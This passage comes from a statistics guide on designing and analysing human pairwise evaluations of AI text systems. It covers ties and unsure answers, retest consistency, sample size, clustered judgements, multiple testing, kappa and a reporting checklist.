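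A separate confidence rating distinguishes how sure annotators are from how large a difference they see. Sun and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 1 to 3 but used them only for quality control. In the analogy study, researchers could also calculate A's win rate at each confidence level. If A wins 57% overall but only 50% among confident annotators, its lead comes from the less confident ones. Researchers still shouldn't drop the less confident answers after seeing the results, because confident people can be wrong too. For example, the students who felt surer about wave-particle duality didn't answer more questions correctly.

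### The same question three days later

Asking people again shows more directly how firm their answers are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, reports a small retest in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, a self-consistency of 68%. The rate was higher for "much better" pairs (34 of 46) than for "slightly better" ones (17 of 29).

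A simple model makes these figures easier to interpret. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. They will give the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times:

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

By the same calculation, people would report their stable preference correctly about 85% of the time when they say "much better" and 71% of the time when they say "slightly better". Weak preferences would then be less reliable but still worth collecting, which supports forced choice.

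The evidence is thin, however. The gap between the two grades is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so it could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counted as a change, so the other 24 comparisons weren't necessarily reversals. All 75 of the original answers favoured one side, so the retest can't show whether people who see no difference still see none three days later. The researchers also selected pairs with large differences, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

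Because the "slightly better" answers were less consistent, the researchers tested their model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can predict what people want, but it would be a poor way to compare systems A and B, because discarding every small difference could make them look further apart than they are.

The analogy study's retest should include some pairs that annotators marked "unsure". An annotator who is unsure about the same pair twice may see no difference, or may still not understand the question. One who switches from "unsure" to A may have slightly preferred A the first time, or may have guessed on the retest.

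### Ties are more common when systems are close

Lee examined ties on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, using pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive judgements. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among near-equal pairs, where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive judgements. Across all the pairs, ties tended to be less common when the winner's lead was larger (correlation −0.575).

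Lee excluded ties when measuring the leads, so ties didn't create this pattern by shrinking them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a similar result on a much smaller scale. Participants compared responses that used their personal details with responses that didn't. For one chatbot, the preferred version won 66% of the decisive judgements, and 9.8% of all answers were ties. For two others, the preferred version won 56% and 57%, and the tie rates were 21.1% and 15.4%.

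Ties are therefore evidence that two systems are close, and dropping them discards some of that evidence. This applies only if annotators chose to call a tie. In a study of news summaries, Zhang, Meng and colleagues had each annotator score single summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They averaged the four scores and counted a tie when an annotator's averages for two summaries were the same. They report similar tie rates for experts (15.9%) and crowd workers (13.9%) and suggest that both groups interpreted the tie option similarly, although neither group had a tie option.

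An annotator who gave one summary 5, 5, 3 and 3 and the other 4, 4, 4 and 4 would count as having chosen a tie because both average 4, despite seeing a difference on every quality. The tie rates in *BayesJudge* show how often averages matched, so they aren't evidence that experts and crowd workers behave alike when they are unsure.

### Three ways to count

With 120 memorability judgements for A, 90 for B and 90 unsure, A's win rate depends on the rule:

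| What happens to the unsure answers | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 120/210 | 57.1% |
| Split them equally | (120 + 45)/300 | 55% |
| Count them against A | 120/300 | 40% |

Counting unsure answers against A gives it 40%, which makes it look like the loser even though the same rule would give B only 30%. The rule is therefore a misleading way to show which system did better. It is useful as a strict test, for example when a school will pay for system A only if most judgements favour it.

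Dropping unsure answers can badly distort the result unless the people who give them would otherwise have chosen like everyone else. In the earlier cricket example, B won 56% of 300 relatability judgements. If the annotators who don't know cricket had answered "unsure" and the researchers had dropped their 120 answers, B would have won 80% of the rest, because the many readers who couldn't understand it would no longer have counted against it.

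Splitting unsure answers equally between the two texts keeps everyone in the total, and *Command A* uses this rule for ties. It is right for annotators who think the texts are equal, but for the others it assumes that half would have chosen each text. In the memorability example, A's win rate would have been 70% if all 90 unsure annotators had picked A, and 40% if all had picked B. The 55% is the midpoint of that range because splitting counts half of them for each text.

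The rule for counting ties can make a large difference to close comparisons. Lee measured the lead in each pair of chatbots as the distance from 50%. A tenth of pairs had a lead below 13.3 percentage points when ties were dropped, 10.5 when they were split and 9.3 when they were counted against one of the chatbots.

Answers that favour neither system shouldn't be split and counted as votes in a significance test. If annotators had no preference and answered independently, a split at least as uneven as 120–90 would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. An analyst who adds 45 of the 90 undecided answers to each side, making it 165–135, will get about 9% and may conclude that A's lead is just noise. That calculation wrongly treats the undecided answers as 90 independent votes that could each have gone either way.

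### Davidson's model

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, because its probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to 100%. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson added a third outcome. With strengths a and b as before, and a number t for how common ties are:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + t√(ab))

P(tie) = t√(ab) / (a + b + t√(ab))

Treating the 90 unsure answers as ties gives A a strength 4/3 of B's, with t at about 0.87. The model predicts exactly the observed 40%, 30% and 30%. With only two systems, it always fits exactly, and dropping the ties would give the same ratio of strengths.

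Adding a third system makes the ties matter, because the model predicts fewer of them when one system is much stronger. Suppose system C beats B in 90% of decisive memorability judgements, but 30% of all answers are still unsure because annotators aren't told how long people have to remember the text. With t at 0.87, the model predicts only 21% ties between systems this far apart. If t stays fixed, the extra unsure answers make C and B look closer, and C's estimated share of decisive judgements falls from 90% to 86%.

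The error is modest here, but an unclear question has made C look weaker, and more unsure answers would make it look weaker still. Davidson's model is suitable when annotators say two texts are equal, but not when they can't tell, because their unsure answers may be unrelated to how close the systems are.

Guo and colleagues build on an older model by Rao and Kupper (1967), which treats a difference as a tie when it is below a threshold. This describes differences too small to call well, but it doesn't account for missing knowledge or an unclear question. *BayesJudge* uses Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each pair. That helps when some pairs are more confusing than others, but its third category still combines ties with ambiguity. If annotators can choose either "equal" or "unsure", researchers can put the equal answers into Davidson's model and report the unsure ones separately.

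### What the unsure rate can reveal

The share of unsure answers for each criterion is itself a result. In the analogy study, annotators were unsure in 30 of 300 judgements on helpfulness and 90 of 300 on memorability. With those answers dropped, A wins 61% on helpfulness and 57% on memorability. These leads look similar, but they do not show that annotators were unsure three times as often about memorability.

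A high unsure rate on memorability may mean that the question was unclear, that the explanations were about equally memorable, or that annotators realised they couldn't predict their own memory. That last reason would be sensible, since such predictions have done poorly in tests. A low unsure rate wouldn't prove that annotators could predict their memory, because someone who picks the explanation they like has no reason to feel unsure.

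In Sun and colleagues' study, these rates varied widely between questions. Annotators chose "both bad / cannot judge" in 11% to 14% of judgements on each of the four questions about individual responses. They never chose it in 500 judgements on the two questions that compared systems across several responses. The overall rate was 8.3%, which doesn't describe any of the six questions well.

The unsure rate is more useful if annotators also pick a reason from the five in the first table. If annotators find the question unclear in 50 of the 90 unsure answers on memorability, the researchers should rewrite the question and collect the judgements again. If the reason for 50 is that the annotator would forget both explanations by tomorrow, both systems need work, and A's 57.1% is little reason to use it.

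## How many judgements are needed, and what must be reported?

A study needs about 731 independent, decisive judgements to have a good chance of distinguishing a 56% win rate from an even split. When three annotators judge the same pair, their answers aren't fully independent, so the analogy study's 300 judgements per criterion provide less information than 300 independent ones would.

### The sample-size rule

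If annotators make n independent decisive judgements and the true win rate is near 50%, the observed win rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n across repeated studies. With 100 judgements, that is five percentage points.

To be significant at the 5% level, an observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For a 90% chance of getting such a result, the true win rate has to be another 1.28 standard deviations away. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then

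δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of judgements.

| True win rate | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 57.1% | 515 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

In the analogy study, A's 57.1% win rate on memorability comes from 210 decisive judgements, well short of 515. If 57.1% is the true figure, a study this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they find. With 210 judgements, A needs almost 57% to reach significance, so if its true win rate is 54%, every significant result in its favour will overestimate that rate.

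Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements, and gives the example of a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the study might need anywhere from 66 judgements to many thousands. Setting δ to the smallest difference that would matter is safer. If a school would switch to system A only for a win rate of 60% or more, the researchers should plan for 263 judgements.

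Close comparisons are common. Lee found that six of 34 chatbot pairs (17.6%) on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgements, had win rates within ten points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which requires about 506 judgements. The share of close pairs was 20% on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, 14.2% for image generators and 41% for systems that write code. The image and code figures are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive judgements.

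For comparison, *Command A* used 800 samples and an average of 65 annotators for a full evaluation. If each sample gave one independent, decisive judgement, 800 would be enough to detect a win rate of about 56%.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose A wins 54 of 100 decisive judgements. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 63%. A could be clearly better, slightly worse or the same. (This is a Wilson interval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends because it stays accurate for win rates near 0% or 100%.)

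To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers first have to decide how small a difference they would ignore. If they would ignore a win rate within five percentage points of 50%, the whole 95% confidence interval should lie between 45% and 55%. This takes about 385 independent judgements, even if the observed win rate is exactly 50%.

The same mistake can happen when comparing groups. In *PLURAL* (2026), a study of aligning models with people's values in different countries, evaluators preferred the researchers' model to the original one 72% of the time in India and 58% in Brazil. Only the Indian result was significant, but that doesn't establish that the model worked better in India than in Brazil, because the Brazilian result might just be less precise. Researchers would need to test the difference between the two countries directly.

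### Why 300 judgements aren't 300 independent ones

If the pump is an unusually good comparison for the heart, all three annotators will probably choose the explanation that uses it. Their answers are strong evidence about that pair of explanations, but the second and third answers add little about how well system A explains other concepts.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

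design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per pair and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same pair. With three judgements per pair and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8, so 300 judgements are equivalent to 300 / 1.8, or about 167, independent ones. A correlation of 0.4 isn't extreme, since it means that two annotators agree on 70% of pairs when each system wins half the time.

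On memorability, annotators gave an average of 2.1 decisive answers per pair, so the design effect is 1.44 and the 210 answers carry about as much information as 146 independent ones. A's lead was just significant when all 210 were treated as independent. With the smaller effective sample, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the lead is no longer significant.

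Whether this correction is necessary depends on what the researchers want to claim. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work showing that the need to correct for clusters depends on how a study draws its sample, not just on whether answers are correlated. If a school will use only these 100 pairs of explanations, the pairs are not a sample of anything larger, and the researchers do not need to correct for them.

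Each annotator's answers are also correlated. For example, someone who likes chatty writing may favour system A throughout. If 30 annotators judge ten pairs each and the correlation within a person's answers is 0.1, the design effect from annotators alone is 1.9. Adding a correlation of 0.4 within pairs raises it to 1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, so the 300 judgements give about as much information as 111 independent ones.

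Statistical tests that ignore which annotator made each judgement can produce many false positives. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, the same numbers as in the analogy study. The simulated systems were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of trials. When the same three annotators judged everything, standard tests found a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. The simulations used scores from 1 to 7, so the exact rates may differ for pairwise judgements.

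*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much it can matter to correct for repeated judgements of the same pairs and by the same annotators. Seven annotators compared 20 pairs of stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-5 won 60% of the 140 judgements. If all 140 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%. The researchers' corrected interval runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%, so GPT-5's lead was not significant.

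### A model with annotators and pairs

The researchers in the story study used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the overall preference while allowing for differences between annotators and between pairs. For the analogy study, it would be

log(P(A)/P(B)) = overall lean + annotator's lean + pair's lean

The left side is zero when A and B are equally likely to win, and positive when A is more likely to win. The annotator's lean is how much more that person favours A than others do, and the pair's lean is how much more A's explanation appeals on that concept than on others. The model treats both leans as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates their widths.

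Suppose the overall lean is 0.29, which gives A a 57% chance of being chosen with a typical annotator and a typical pair. If an annotator with a lean of 0.4 judges the pair about the heart, which has a lean of 0.5, the total is 1.19 and A's chance rises to 77%. If the same person then judges a concept with a lean of −1.0, the total is −0.31 and A's chance falls to 42%. The main result is the interval around the overall lean. If it includes zero, the study hasn't shown that either system is better.

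The model can't make up for a tiny panel, because three annotators provide very little information about how much readers in general differ. *GYROval* mentions a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for a related method, which most annotation studies don't reach.

### More annotators or more pairs?

Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of judgements, comparing systems worked better with one judgement per summary than with several. If 30% of answers are still unsure, the analogy study needs about 740 answers to detect a 57.1% win rate on memorability with one annotator per concept, and about 1,060 with three.

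*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) particularly recommends more workers per item, but in its simulations, adding workers also increased the total number of judgements. Steen and Markert kept that total fixed, so the seemingly opposite advice is compatible. Extra annotators help, but spending the same money on new concepts helps more.

The 2020 simulations also suggest that the analogy study's design is too small to detect subtle differences. In these simulations, which were based on studies that used rating scales, three workers and 100 items were too few unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Three annotations per item was also the most common choice among the 2019 papers the researchers surveyed.

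Some pairs still need several annotators, because otherwise researchers can't measure agreement. With 300 judgements per criterion, they could give 30 concepts to three annotators each and another 210 to one annotator each. This requires 240 concepts instead of 100, so it won't work if the study is about a fixed list of concepts.

### Testing three criteria at once

If there is no real difference on any criterion, each test has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

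1 − 0.95³ = 14%

The tests probably won't be independent, because of the halo effect. If annotators gave identical answers to all three questions, the chance of a false positive would be only 5%, but any false positive would appear on all three criteria and look much more convincing.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which van der Lee and colleagues describe. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with three criteria each p-value (the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if there were no preference) must be below 1.67%. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. Suppose the p-values are 0.005 for helpfulness, 0.03 for relatability and 0.08 for memorability.

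1. Compare the smallest, 0.005, with 0.05/3, or 0.0167. It is lower, so the helpfulness result is significant.
2. Compare the next, 0.03, with 0.05/2, or 0.025. It is higher, so relatability is not significant.
3. Stop. Memorability isn't significant either.

Researchers need to count every test they run, including those they leave out of the paper. Testing three criteria in four age groups makes 12 tests, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold rises to 46%. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction for multiple testing to all comparisons.

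The story study reports 18 intervals, one for each combination of six questions and three pairs of models, not corrected for multiple comparisons. Five exclude 50%, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of these five differences are therefore probably real, but it would be unwise to rely on the weakest, a 65% win rate on engagement with an interval that starts at 50.1%.

Researchers do not need to correct for multiple comparisons if they name one main criterion before collecting data and treat the others as exploratory. They also do not need to if they will call A better only when it wins significantly on all three criteria, because one lucky result is then not enough. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend preregistering studies that test a hypothesis, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Preregistration also stops researchers from choosing a rule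 for excluding annotators after seeing which one helps their system.

### What low agreement means

Annotators may disagree because they are careless, the question is unclear, they react differently to the texts, or the texts are almost equally good. Researchers need more than an agreement figure to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Likely signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | People change their answers to repeated pairs and fail easy reading questions | Exclude them, using a rule chosen in advance |
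| An unclear question | People's reasons show that they are answering different questions | Rewrite the question and collect new answers |
| Different reactions | People repeat their own answers, and agree more within certain groups | Report each group's results |
| Nearly equal texts | Ties are common, and answers change mostly on close pairs | Report that the systems are close |

Comparing agreement across criteria can also help show whether carelessness is the cause of low agreement, since careless annotators usually disagree on every criterion. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators had a kappa of 0.63 on completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 on relevancy, structural clarity and scope. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low values, because the same annotators agreed much more on completeness.

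The seven annotators in the story study agreed on only 53.9% of answers, with an average alpha of 0.070. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste. They may be right, but their checks don't rule out the alternatives:

- Removing any one annotator changed the overall win rate by at most 4.1 points. This shows that no individual decided the result, but removing someone who clicked at random might not change it much either.
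- For six of the seven, the overall preference matched at least one of the detailed answers fairly well. The halo effect could produce this, and so could clicking the same side for every question.
- All seven agreed on three of the 60 pairs. If everyone had guessed, about one pair would still have been unanimous.

The fastest annotator typically took 108 seconds to read two stories of about 500 words each and answer six questions. Even if the questions took no time, that means reading more than 550 words a minute. The researchers kept this annotator's answers partly because the annotator was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Showing some pairs twice would have been a better test of whether the answers were reliable. Annotators also couldn't choose a tie, so some of the disagreement may come from people who saw no difference between the stories.

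Low agreement doesn't always make a comparison of systems unreliable. In Steen and Markert's annotation experiments, alpha was between 0.18 and 0.43. But when they split the data into halves with no annotators or documents in common, the systems' scores in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, because individual quirks had largely averaged out. The experiments compared only five sources of summaries, some with very different scores, so the result may not hold for two similar systems.

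### When kappa is low but agreement is high

Kappa can be low for two annotators who usually agree, if both choose A 90% of the time. Over 200 pairs, their answers might look like this:

| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses A | 165 | 15 |
| First annotator chooses B | 15 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 85% of the 200 pairs, but kappa is only 0.17. If their agreements had been split evenly, with 85 for A and 85 for B, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

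In real data, kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers balanced the two categories without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), scores for the form of legal summaries were identical 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. Measures for larger groups of annotators have the same problem, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*.

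The low kappa in the table is still informative, because when one annotator chose B, the other agreed only a quarter of the time. This hardly matters if the researchers only want to know whether A usually wins, but they can't rely on a single annotator to find the concepts that B explains better. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each category as well as kappa, which would show the problem clearly.

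### Repeating a study

Agreement within one group of annotators doesn't show whether another group would reach the same result. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ReproHum #0033-3* by repeating a 2022 study of fluency. Two new annotators scored the same kind of material, 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms, from 1 to 4.

| | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
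| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExpert | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.63 | 0.45 |

In the reproduction, the three systems finished in the same order as in the original, with similar gaps between them. This is encouraging for comparisons between systems, although three systems would finish in the same order by chance one time in six. But every score was lower, so the reproduction did not support the original claim that the best system was close to "very" fluent.

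The original annotators were trained, and one was an author of the paper. The new annotators weren't trained because the original paper didn't describe the training, and the team couldn't obtain the original fluency instructions either. One new annotator found "fluency" ambiguous and took factual accuracy into account. Any of these differences could explain the lower agreement, but the missing details make it impossible to tell which did.

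### A reporting checklist

Older studies often left out details about their annotators. Van der Lee and colleagues found that only 55% of papers with a human evaluation gave the number of participants. Steen and Markert found that 26 of 95 summary evaluations fully described how the work was divided between annotators. Without that information, readers can't tell whether 300 judgements came from three people or 300.

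Gehrmann and colleagues offer a checklist for human evaluations, but parts of it are easy to satisfy. A paper passes the item on sample size if it mentions any power analysis or estimate of the size of the difference. The checklist below requires details that would let a reader find specific errors.

| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact questions, definitions and answer options | A criterion whose name doesn't match what annotators judged |
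| How researchers recruited, trained and excluded annotators | A panel that doesn't resemble the intended readers |
| Order of the texts and of the questions | A preference for one side of the screen, or answers copied between criteria |
| Numbers of pairs and annotators, judgements per pair, and pairs per annotator | Related answers counted as independent ones |
| Smallest difference that matters, and the planned sample size | Systems called equal because the study was too small |
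| Main criterion, analysis plan and every test run | A lucky result selected from many |
| Counts of A, B, tie and unsure for each criterion, and the rule for the win rate | A lead that depends on leaving people out |
| Win rates with intervals that allow for annotators and pairs | A chance lead presented as a real one |
| Raw agreement, kappa, agreement on each option, and self-consistency | Guessing, or a low kappa that arises because one system usually wins |
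| Results for each group of readers | An average that conceals a divided audience |
| Which results are judged and which are measured | A prediction presented as a proven benefit |
| The texts and anonymised answers, with a code for each annotator and pair | Mistakes in the analysis that only a recalculation would reveal |
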